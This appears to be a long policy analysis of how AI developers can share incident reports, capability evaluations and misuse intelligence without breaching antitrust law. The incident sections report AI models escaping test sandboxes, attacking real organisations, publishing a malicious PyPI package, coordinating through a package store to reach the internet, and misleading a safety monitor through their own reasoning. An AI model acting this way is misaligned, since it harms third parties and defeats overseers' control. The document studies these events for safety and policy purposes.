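The sponsors tried to attach the exemption to the defense bill because Congress passes one almost every year, which gives smaller measures a better chance of becoming law. The Senate ordered the July amendment "to lie on the table", a routine step that kept it available for a vote. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the legislation earlier in the year. The exemption remains a proposal because the House and Senate still have to agree on a single text, which may not include it. In November, the industries that wanted to renew the 2015 Act were still asking Congress to do so through the defense bill.

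### Exemption, guidance or neither

The agencies could also act without Congress. Their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, since withdrawn, treated information about price, cost, output, customers and strategic planning as more likely to cause concern, according to the FTC. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what should replace them, with comments due by 24 April. The FTC's announcement listed information and data sharing among the subjects that might need guidance. In the announcement, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said the previous administration had withdrawn the guidelines "entirely out of spite and resentment" and left millions of businesses without guidance.

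When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce polled antitrust experts in November, they still discussed guidance on AI safety as something yet to come.

According to Just Security, those who used the consultation to ask for guidance on AI security included RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, and the Law Reform Institute. The Competitive Enterprise Institute and Mercatus usually argue for less government regulation, so support for guidance extends beyond AI safety circles. Asking for guidance does not imply support for a statutory exemption, though the Law Reform Institute wants both.

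In Just Security, the authors base their case for the bill mainly on what happened with cybersecurity. The 2014 statement left enough doubt that Congress had to legislate 20 months later. They concede that the 2015 Act may not have changed much about what companies could lawfully do, but they think it made the law far clearer. They also argue that existing procedures do not suit AI research. For example, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act lets companies avoid triple damages by notifying the government of a joint research venture, but it generally requires a formal arrangement, and a researcher who has just found a flaw may only want to make a phone call.

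This is a reasonable argument, but it includes no figures to show that companies shared more after 2015 than before. The institute advised the bill's sponsors, and their summary lists it as a supporter along with Google, a frontier developer that could use the exemption.

Most of the experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. One wanted the Justice Department and the FTC to respond faster when companies ask about a specific plan. Another preferred guidance to a statute because agencies can update it more easily as the technology changes. A third thought that a standard-setting body could deal with safety under current law. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing that explicit coordination without clear limits would lead to a "slippery slope". The Chamber chose the experts and published their answers anonymously, so the results do not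 measure opinion among antitrust lawyers generally.

The Chamber's question was also narrower than its headline suggests. It asked how the law should treat companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, not companies that share a jailbreak or a list of suspicious internet addresses. The panel's opposition therefore applies mostly to the part of the bill on coordinated delay. Someone could agree with the majority and still support an exemption for technical warnings.

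Other sceptics distrust the companies' motives. Ferguson's doubts about companies that seek both regulation and an exemption have an economic basis. A large developer can afford expensive safety tests more easily than a start-up can, so it may gain from rules that make such tests normal, and an exemption would let it work out the details with its main rivals. The part of the bill on information sharing would still let a start-up sue over a boycott, but the savings clause does not apply to coordinated delay. To challenge a delay, the start-up would have to argue that the agreement had a purpose other than safety. One member of the Chamber's panel thought that developers had already shown they lack the incentive to keep their models safe, and that the government should regulate them directly instead of relaxing antitrust law.

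The Trump administration has been sceptical at times, but in April 2026 it promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, according to Just Security. The agencies could keep much of that promise by publishing an AI version of the 2014 statement. It could give examples of what rivals may share, such as account indicators and attack methods, and what they should leave out, such as customer data and launch plans. Private plaintiffs could still sue, but judges would have the agencies' reasoning to consider. Guidance could do much less to protect an agreement to delay a release. The agencies can promise not to bring a case, but if a customer sues, only Congress can stop a court from condemning the agreement as an illegal restriction on output.

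## What do incident and near-miss reports reveal about a company's business?

An incident report describes a harmful or potentially harmful event involving an AI system. A near miss is an event that stopped short of harm. Engineers write up both to explain what went wrong, but a thorough report also records which model failed, who was using it and how heavily, and when the company fixed it. A rival could use those facts to win customers or plan a launch.

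### The fields of a report

Suppose a developer's coding agent, a model that carries out programming tasks on its own, deletes a customer's database because someone hid an instruction in a file it read. Rivals with similar agents need to know what the instruction looked like, what permissions the agent had and how to prevent the deletion. They don't need to know that the customer was a large bank, or that the agent ran on a model the developer hasn't announced. A full report would usually have nine fields:

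| Field | What a rival could infer | Does a rival need it to prevent a repeat? |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Which product is weak, or that an unannounced model exists | Only if it runs or resells that model |
| Release status | How close the next product is | No |
| Date of the incident | What stage a model had reached by then | Roughly, to know which logs to search |
| Trigger (the prompt, task or setting) | Usually little | Yes |
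| Root cause | Little if it is a software flaw, more if it lies in the sender's training methods | Yes |
| Affected customers | Whom the sender serves and who may want to leave | No |
| Extent of use | Sales volume and growth | No |
| Remedy | How the sender protects its models | Yes, in general terms |
| Date of the fix | When a delayed product may launch | Rarely |

The answers in the last column have exceptions. A cloud company that hosts the sender's model needs the version number to withdraw the right one. If the flaw is in software that several developers use, those developers also need the software's name and the date of its repair. The sender can usually describe the remedy as "require a person to approve every deletion" without disclosing the design of its approval system.

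### Anthropic's account of its 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own tests and described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and examined why the models had behaved as they did.

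All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also did not specify which systems were part of the exercise. The models then attacked real organisations. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked a password or key, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

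In September, Anthropic named three of the four models: an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. It described the fourth as an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. It also gave the cause, the length of the runs (about 10 to 34 hours) and the size of its search (roughly 481 million transcripts). It withheld the names of the organisations its models had attacked, published only one of the transcripts and did not say whether it planned to release the research model.

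Affected customers and extent of use, the most obviously commercial fields, did not arise because these were Anthropic's own tests. The 481 million transcripts came from safety tests, training environments and other internal records, so they contain no sales information. A rival could learn about Anthropic's development work, mainly that it had an unannounced model about as capable as Mythos 5. Other developers didn't need to know that to secure their own tests.

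The Opus 4.6 incident shows that the timing of a report affects how much it reveals. The incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, when the company could call Opus 4.6 an older model. If Anthropic had noticed the problem immediately and told its rivals which model was involved, they would have learned that a new version of Opus was already in testing.

Anthropic's explanation of the root cause also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values or judgment. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their task recklessly. A root cause can become more sensitive as an investigation goes deeper. Here the explanation went from being mostly about a testing company's network to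 being about the quality of Anthropic's products and how it trains them.

Even so, Anthropic could have shared much of the September analysis without naming a model. In one experiment, it reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope. The model stopped at once 90 percent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its response, but only 40 percent of the time when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic also found that one of its monitors would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. Any developer can respond by repeating reminders and not letting a monitor rely on the model's own account.

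Comparisons between models are harder to share safely. In a replica of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A rival's sales staff could quote the 80 percent figure to any business that still uses Mythos 5.

Anthropic also used the assessment to support "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development". That statement would be risky in a private incident report to rivals, because a plaintiff could call it an invitation to slow development together, much as the subscribers who sued in September treat Dario Amodei's essay as an offer.

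### OpenAI's and Google's accounts

OpenAI published far more about its plans. In its first post, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the break-in to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it already sold, and "an even more capable pre-release model". A reader could reasonably have expected the second model to go on sale soon. A week later, OpenAI explained that this model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. The correction mattered to anyone trying to predict OpenAI's next product, but it didn't change what other developers should do about their test environments.

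OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The company reported that it had paused a major stage of training on its latest models intended for release, that its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold, and that the security work had caused "significant cost and delays to frontier research". In the accompanying technical report, OpenAI said that another internal model, which had broken into the company's own systems on 19 July, came from the same family as its next model, Astra. If OpenAI had told only its rivals, these would have been the most sensitive facts in the incident record, because they concern what OpenAI will sell next and how soon. Because OpenAI published them, customers and investors learned them too.

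The technical report also shows which names other companies need. The agents had escaped through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing software packages. Any developer that used Artifactory in the same way needed to know about the flaws, and OpenAI named both the program and the company. It referred to another service only as "Organization 1". The agents had stored files there using a customer's account, but OpenAI found no evidence of wider damage to the service, so its name would have helped other developers very little.

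Google disclosed the least. According to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), a Google vice-president confirmed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. The model had guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. She said it stopped each time it identified the company as real. The report named neither the version of Gemini nor the three companies, so a rival would have learned almost nothing about Google's business. The rival would also have learned little about why the model behaved as it did.

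In the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), TechSpot accuses Google of keeping the incidents quiet "for months". Google may not have known for that long. Irregular, the outside company whose misconfigured environment had led to Anthropic's incidents, also ran these tests, and it said it notified all the affected developers in late July. Unless Google had already found the problem itself, it would have known for about seven weeks before the press reports.

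Irregular's role also suggests a way to warn rivals without exposing any of them. A supplier can tell all its customers that its test environment had an open internet connection and that they should check their records, without saying whose model got out. However, a supplier that works for several developers also knows a lot about their unreleased models. Irregular explained in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had timed its own post to let some of the parties finish their disclosures. That is ordinary courtesy, but if Irregular passed one customer's test schedule to another, it would become the third party in an information exchange.

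The events of July also suggest that a short warning can be enough to prompt another company to look for similar incidents. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's first post and found its three incidents the next day. OpenAI had not yet published anything about Astra or its delayed training run. Anthropic needed to know only that models could get out of a supposedly closed test.

### How an incident rate reveals sales

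Some of the most revealing figures in a report look like ordinary safety statistics. Suppose a developer tells its rivals that its coding agent caused 12 serious incidents last quarter, a rate of 0.4 per million agent sessions. Anyone can divide the number of incidents by the rate:

12 ÷ 0.4 = 30

The agent therefore ran about 30 million sessions, which is the developer's sales volume for that product. The next quarter, the developer might report 18 incidents at a rate of 0.3 per million sessions to show that the agent has become safer. Its rivals could then work out that sessions have doubled to 60 million.

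Ordinary rounding does not hide much about the number of sessions. If the developer rounded the first rate to one decimal place, the true figure was between 0.35 and 0.45, so there were between about 27 million and 34 million sessions. That range is still useful to a competitor deciding how much to spend on its own coding agent.

The developer could report only the number of incidents. Twelve incidents could come from 3 million sessions at a rate of 4 per million, or from 300 million sessions at a rate of 0.04 per million. Rivals would learn that the problem had happened more than once, but they could not calculate sales from the count alone. A rival might still guess if its own agent had the same flaw and it assumed that both products failed equally often.

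Alternatively, the developer could leave out the count and give a broad band, such as "between 0.1 and 1 incident per million sessions". This tells other safety teams roughly how common the problem is, which is usually all they need to decide how urgently to fix it. Giving a count of 12 incidents as well as the band would weaken the protection, but competitors could still only work out that the developer had between 12 million and 120 million sessions.

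The same calculation can reveal how many customers a company has. If a report says a fault affected 40,000 accounts, "or 0.2 percent of users", the company has 20 million users. A rival that receives only the percentage in a private warning may find the number of accounts in a press release, so whoever approves the warning needs to check what the company has already published.

Rates based on tests are much safer to disclose. In July, Anthropic reported that its three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs it had reviewed. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had a similar problem that month. Willison (2026) quotes its finding of 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two exercises. In both cases, the larger number is a count of tests, so it reveals something about the testing programme but nothing about sales.

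### Why near misses reveal more about development

Serious incidents often become public because someone outside the company has been harmed and may complain, sue or issue a statement. Hugging Face, for example, announced the break-in five days before OpenAI disclosed its role. A near miss usually has no victim, so nobody outside the company hears about it. When a developer privately describes one to a rival, almost all of the information may be new to the rival.

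Near misses also often happen in training or testing, before a model is on sale. OpenAI had several in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. On 8 May, an agent in a training run tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file, and agents began using such notes as a message board to help one another. By late May, some agents had reached the internet, and an OpenAI team had noticed some of this activity. The public learned of these events only from OpenAI's August report, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covered. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

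A warning in late May could have helped any company that gave its agents a shared package store. It could have been limited to the risk that agents may leave notes for one another in the store and use it to reach the internet, along with advice to separate their accounts and block outside requests. A full near-miss report would also have revealed that OpenAI was training several new research models, including at least one to be more persistent and work better in teams. Rivals would have learned from those details what OpenAI was trying to build.

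Waiting until such details were out of date would have delayed the warning too long. The agents regained access to the internet on 8 July, about six weeks after the team's first observations. A three-month delay, as in the old health-care safety zone, would have pushed the warning to late August, well after the break-in. For near misses, it is better to remove the details about the model and send the rest quickly.

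Removing those details can make it harder for recipients to judge whether their own models are capable enough to cause the same problem. A developer can often solve this by referring to a product already on sale. In OpenAI's case, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also used the message board and reproduced one of the attacks on Hugging Face, so OpenAI could have shown that the danger was real without mentioning its prototype. That approach would not work if only the unreleased model had the dangerous ability.

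Near misses are also the events that developers are most likely to share with one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argued in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) that many near misses will fall below the threshold for formal reports to a government and are better suited to voluntary channels. This makes sense for safety, since minor reports could overwhelm a regulator. But it also means that rivals may regularly receive the reports that reveal the most about unreleased models.

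The Forum's agreement lets members use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, tests and incident response, so a recipient may not pass a near-miss report to its product team. Neither this rule nor the AI bill's limits on reuse can make people forget what they have read, so leaving out the details is the stronger protection. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of nine safety-critical industries, treats reporters' anonymity as one of the main design choices. But the Forum has only six members, so a distinctive test or tool could easily identify the sender.

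### Reporting to a government

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to a California State Assembly analysis, these include harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft of a model or loss of control over it that leads to death or injury. They also include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior. Anthropic's four incidents probably did not meet this definition, since Anthropic reported no injuries and found that its models had not tried to conceal what they did.

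The law asks for surprisingly little. The text of the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires the state's reporting form to include four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a model

A developer normally has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The form does not have to cover customers, sales volume or the date of a fix. Of the four items it must cover, the most commercially revealing is probably whether the incident involved internal use of a model, because that model may be unreleased.

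Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They do this every three months, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. These summaries could reveal more than an incident report because they arrive regularly and cover models the public may never have seen.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the authorities. In California, developers must publish their safety protocols, but incident reports are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. Seed Daily reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's SB 53, contrasted the state's public disclosure requirement with the EU's reliance on private disclosures to government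 agencies. His contrast holds for safety protocols but not for incident reports.

A developer's report to California raises a different antitrust question from a message to a rival, even if the wording is identical. California's Office of Emergency Services does not sell AI models, so it can't use a launch date or a sales figure to compete. Filing a legally required report is also not an agreement with a competitor, which Section 1 of the Sherman Act would require. The developer can therefore tell the state which unreleased model failed and how the failure affected its plans, but should leave both facts out of a warning to rivals.

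The state can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it must first strongly consider the risk to trade secrets. From 2027 it must publish an annual report that combines and anonymises the incidents it has reviewed. If only two or three developers report anything in a year, each may be able to recognise the others' incidents, so the state may have to describe them in very general terms.

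None of this protects a developer that sends a copy of its state filing to a competitor. SB 53 requires the developer to inform the government, not its competitors, and filing the information confidentially does not make it public. The developer would have to edit the copy as carefully as any other private warning, starting with the line about internal use.

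## Do dangerous-capability results show where a rival's models are heading?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help cause severe harm, for example by breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. Customers pay for many of the same skills, so a result can reveal how good a developer's next product will be. How much it reveals depends on the form of the result and which model it describes. The result's age also matters, but less than one might expect.

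### How an evaluation works

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could carry out a serious cyberattack. It starts with a set of tasks, say 100 practice computers for the model to break into. It then chooses a version of the model, either one already on sale or a *checkpoint*, a copy saved partway through training. It gives the model tools, such as a command line and a program for guessing passwords, and writes prompts meant to draw out the model's full ability. The model's score is the share of tasks it completes. The developer compares this score with a threshold, the level at which it has decided to add safeguards or hold the model back.

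Developers often switch off some safeguards for these tests, because a model that refuses every task would get a low score even if it had the skill. Limited tools or poor prompts can also hide a model's skill. A model that solves 40 of the 100 tasks with one attempt at each might solve 60 with ten attempts and better software. A rival that receives only the score can't tell which conditions produced it, so a full description of the test makes the score more useful to other safety teams but also reveals more about the model.

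METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses a score that is easier to interpret. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's *time horizon* as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. To measure this, they timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then had models attempt the same ones.

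### Skills that customers also pay for

To break into a practice computer, a model has to read unfamiliar code, write programs, plan many steps ahead and recover when something fails. Businesses want the same abilities in a coding agent. In biology, a model that can explain why a laboratory procedure failed could help a terrorist or a drug company. METR's time horizons help outsiders judge the risk from AI that speeds up AI research, and they also show how much software work a model can take over from an engineer.

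Some tests are less relevant to sales because they measure abilities few customers would pay for, such as evading the developer's monitoring. A developer that reports a result on such a narrow task reveals less about its products than one that reports an overall cyber score.

How much a rival learns depends on the correlation between the dangerous-capability score and general ability. If the correlation is *r*, knowing the score shrinks the standard deviation of the rival's uncertainty about general ability to √(1 − *r*²) of its original size. With a correlation of 0.9, about 44 percent of the uncertainty remains, so a cyber score would be a good guide to the sender's overall progress, but at 0.5 about 87 percent remains and the rival has learned little.

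Even a high correlation can mislead if it comes from comparing old models with new ones, since new models are better at almost everything. A frontier developer already knows that a competitor's next model will beat last year's and wants to know whether it will also beat the developer's own. The best current models are close enough in ability that different tests may rank them differently.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on a general index compiled by Epoch AI, a research group. But when Epoch graded the models on tasks from its own work, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable. If a broad index can miss a difference that large, a biology score alone is unlikely to show which product a customer would prefer.

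Cyber scores are probably a better guide to a developer's coding products than to most of its others. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Models are easier to train in those fields because computers can check the answers automatically. Most cyber tests can also be checked this way, so a jump in a developer's cyber score may signal a better coding agent but not a better legal assistant.

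### Four forms of result

The same evaluation can produce results of very different sensitivity. This table runs from the least revealing form to the most revealing:

| Form of result | What a rival can learn |
|---|---|
| Yes or no on a threshold | Whether the model is above or below one level |
| Score for a released model | Little that it could not learn by paying for access and running the test |
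| Score for an unreleased model | Roughly how good the next product will be |
| Scores from several checkpoints in one training run | How fast the next product is improving and when it may be ready |

A yes-or-no answer about whether an unreleased model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold may be more sensitive than a detailed score for a model that anyone can buy. If the developer has published a policy of adding safeguards above the threshold, a "yes" also suggests that it has extra work to do before launch.

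How much a result reveals about a rival's progress also depends on how the threshold is defined. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that the company meets it if its models are improving, or are expected to improve, at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. If Anthropic privately told a rival that it had met this threshold, the rival would learn that Anthropic's pace had at least doubled, or was expected to, as well as that a model had passed a safety limit.

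Cotra also reports that Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies use an S-1 to describe facts and risks that may affect the value of their shares, so a result that belongs in one probably matters commercially as well as for safety.

Yes-or-no answers are also less precise than they look. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and other non-public data. If experts with that access can't be sure whether a model has crossed a threshold, a rival should be cautious about planning around a yes-or-no answer.

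Anthropic has treated conclusions as less sensitive than the measurements behind them. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is closer to protecting trade secrets than to complying with antitrust law, but the same evidence could also help rivals predict Anthropic's next model.

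Anthropic let METR publish one series of measurements. According to Cotra, the series came from an internal version of Epoch's index and showed capabilities improving about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. Because METR published the series, no rival gained a private advantage from it.

### Extrapolating from a series

A series of scores is the most sensitive form because a rival can extend it into the future. Imagine that a developer sends its competitors cyber scores from a model in training: 40 percent in week 4, 48 percent in week 6 and 56 percent in week 8. The score is rising by four points a week. If the developer's current product scores 80 percent, a rival can estimate when the new model will catch up with it:

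8 + (80 − 56) ÷ 4 = 14

The answer is week 14. Scores usually rise more slowly as they approach 100 percent, but fitting a standard S-shaped curve to the same three figures only moves the estimate to week 15. Training does not always go this smoothly, and a developer may change its methods halfway through, but a break in the pattern is also informative. A score that stops rising suggests that the run is in trouble, and a sudden jump suggests that the developer has found a better technique. Knowing how much computing power the run uses would also help the rival predict the model's eventual ability.

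Other safety teams need to know that models of roughly this strength can now break into a certain kind of system, and how to test for it. A single statement that the model has crossed a defined danger level gives them most of that, so they rarely need the whole series of results.

Even a single statement can cause serious antitrust problems if companies have agreed how to respond to it. Felstead examines a proposal by the researchers Alaga and Schuett under which developers would learn whenever a competitor's model failed a dangerous-capability evaluation, and would then pause their own work on similar models. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat a contract between developers to do this as a per se illegal restriction on output. Separate contracts with a shared auditor might not solve the problem, because one company's failed test would still lead another company to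 pause its work. However, an independent auditor and objective tests would give the companies a better argument that the scheme should be judged under the rule of reason.

### How quickly results go out of date

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had gone from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. At that rate, the frontier moves ahead of an old result by a factor of 2 raised to the power of its age in months divided by 3.6:

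- After three months, 2^(3 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 1.8.
- After a year, 2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10.

Suppose a developer's best model could handle ten-hour tasks in September. If the developer keeps pace with the trend, its best model will handle tasks of about 18 hours by December and about 100 hours by the following September.

The factors depend on which estimate one uses. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days. At that rate, a three-month-old result would be behind by a factor of 1.6 and a year-old one by a factor of about 7. The factors also describe the length of tasks, not their difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

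No settled legal rule determines whether a result becomes "historic" after three months. The former US safety zone for health-care surveys required data more than three months old, while the European Commission has in past cases treated company data as historical after a year. AI developers might argue that three months should be enough because their field moves so fast.

The numbers give them only limited support. The frontier time horizon less than doubles in three months, a change smaller than some possible measurement errors. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human task times, as large as the usual variation between people, would shift models' time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A rival deciding whether to bring forward a launch would probably make the same choice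 with September's figure as with December's. The change over a year, a factor of 10, is much harder to ignore.

Even then, a rival may be able to update an old result. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so the trend is steadier than the individual scores. A competitor with a three-month-old figure can multiply it by 1.8 to estimate the current one.

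Anyone can project a trend from published scores. A private result is more useful because it shows how far one company is ahead of or behind that trend. Suppose the trend for public models pointed to 10 hours in September, and a developer told its rivals that its unreleased model had reached 20. That model would be one doubling, or about 3.6 months, ahead. The 20-hour figure would be out of date by December, but the rivals might still assume that the developer had a lead of about 3.6 months. They could be wrong, because leads can shrink quickly, but they would be planning with information that nobody else had.

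METR's public figures don't give competitors the same information. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers public models, omits some releases, and may include others only some time after they come out. It usually doesn't cover the internal model that would matter most to a competitor.

A better objection to the idea that trends make old results sensitive is that benchmark trends may be poor guides to real products. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their own internal AI use. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times Google's. A competitor that took a benchmark score literally could therefore greatly overestimate what customers could do with the next model.

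But a frontier developer can interpret the score using its own models, because it knows how they did on similar tests and how well they perform in its own offices. If a rival's unreleased model scores about the same as one of them, the developer can make a reasonable guess about the rival's product. Naam's comparison is a stronger warning for investors and forecasters than for the few companies that would take part in a private exchange.

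For company-specific scores, a rule tied to the product is therefore more useful than a fixed waiting period. A developer could share a score only after it has released the tested model, or after a newer release has clearly overtaken that model. If a danger is too urgent to wait, the developer could share the method of attack and a yes-or-no answer without the score.

### The 2025 joint evaluation

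In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, using only models that had already been released. Each company used its own safety tests, and both published their findings in August. They examined how the models tended to behave, often in situations designed to provoke bad behavior. They did not measure whether the models could help build weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

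OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface, after Anthropic relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models. The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they were generally less resistant to jailbreaks than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In tests of whether models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more things up. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming, in which a model deceives people to pursue a hidden aim.

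PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* says that Anthropic looked for flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety tests and oversight. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reports no extreme misalignment in any model. Anthropic found o3 better behaved than its own Opus 4 on most measures. It was more concerned about GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, particularly because they cooperated more readily with harmful requests.

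These results showed little about where either company's models were heading. They were relevant to quality, since a business that needs answers would want to know about a 70 percent refusal rate. But customers received the results too, and VentureBeat presented the exercise partly as a way to help businesses choose between models. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time it published, so Anthropic's findings no longer described OpenAI's newest product.

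Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain why testing was limited to released models. He also sees the limit as a possible shortcoming, since deeper cooperation would allow more proactive testing. But he writes in his longer paper that a competitor with access to a non-public model may be able to infer market-sensitive information from it, which is a legal reason for caution. Access is more revealing than any of the four forms of result, because a tester who can question an unreleased model can run any benchmark, including ones unrelated to safety.

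Relations between the companies were also tense. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier in August because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. Even with a written assurance from the Justice Department, Anthropic might not have wanted to give OpenAI an unreleased model.

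OpenAI called the exercise the "first major cross-lab exercise in safety and alignment testing" and recommended more standardised tests for future ones. It thought independent evaluators, such as the US and British governments' AI testing bodies, could be especially useful for this. They could also solve part of the access problem. When METR examined Anthropic's private data in 2026, it learned things that would have been highly sensitive if OpenAI had learned them, but METR doesn't sell a competing model.

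### Sharing the test instead of the result

Developers can help one another find dangerous abilities without revealing their own scores by sharing tasks, scoring software and advice on drawing out a model's skills. Each company can then test its own models in private. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes one such tool, Petri, which uses AI agents to create test situations for other models. Anthropic released it as open-source software.

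Some tests are too dangerous to publish because they contain knowledge an attacker would want. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have already developed private test datasets, and the Forum plans to use its information-sharing agreement for more tools of this kind. Exchanging tests may also have more legal protection than exchanging results. Felstead argues that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which directs courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, would probably cover companies that design attack tests together or exchange technical benchmarks. The Act does not cover exchanges of information about sales, prices or marketing unless the research reasonably requires them.

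Test methods can still reveal something about a developer's models. METR acknowledged in January that even its updated collection had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. If a developer asks its competitors for tests that would take a skilled person a month, they may infer that its unreleased model already passes the hardest tests available. The developer can avoid this by contributing tasks that range from easy to far beyond any current model, or by letting an outside organisation make the request.

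Prompts and tools can be commercially valuable too. Software that raises a model's cyber score by 20 points, for example by letting it check its work and try again, may also improve a coding agent. As with other know-how, sharing prompts and tools is mainly a trade-secret problem.

The main antitrust risk from sharing methods comes later, if the companies also exchange results. When six developers use six different cyber tests, a score of 60 percent at one company may be no better than 40 percent at another. Once they all use the same tasks, tools and prompts, the scores show which company is ahead and by how much. Developers that adopt a common test therefore have more reason to keep their scores private, or to let an outside evaluator collect them and report only whether any model has crossed the danger level.

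## When does misuse intelligence become customer data?

Misuse intelligence is information about who is abusing AI models and how. Unlike test results, which describe a company's own model, it describes people outside the company, who usually have accounts. A rival learns almost nothing about the sender's customers from a warning that covers only the method of attack. A warning that identifies accounts or shows how account holders use the service contains customer data, and it becomes more sensitive as it covers more customers who have done nothing wrong.

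### Seven layers

Misuse intelligence comes in layers, which this table lists roughly from the least revealing to the most:

| Layer | What defenders gain | What a rival learns about customers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack technique | A flaw to look for in their own models | Almost nothing |
| Malicious prompt, or its hash | A way to find the same prompt in their own logs | Usually nothing, unless the prompt contains a customer's data |
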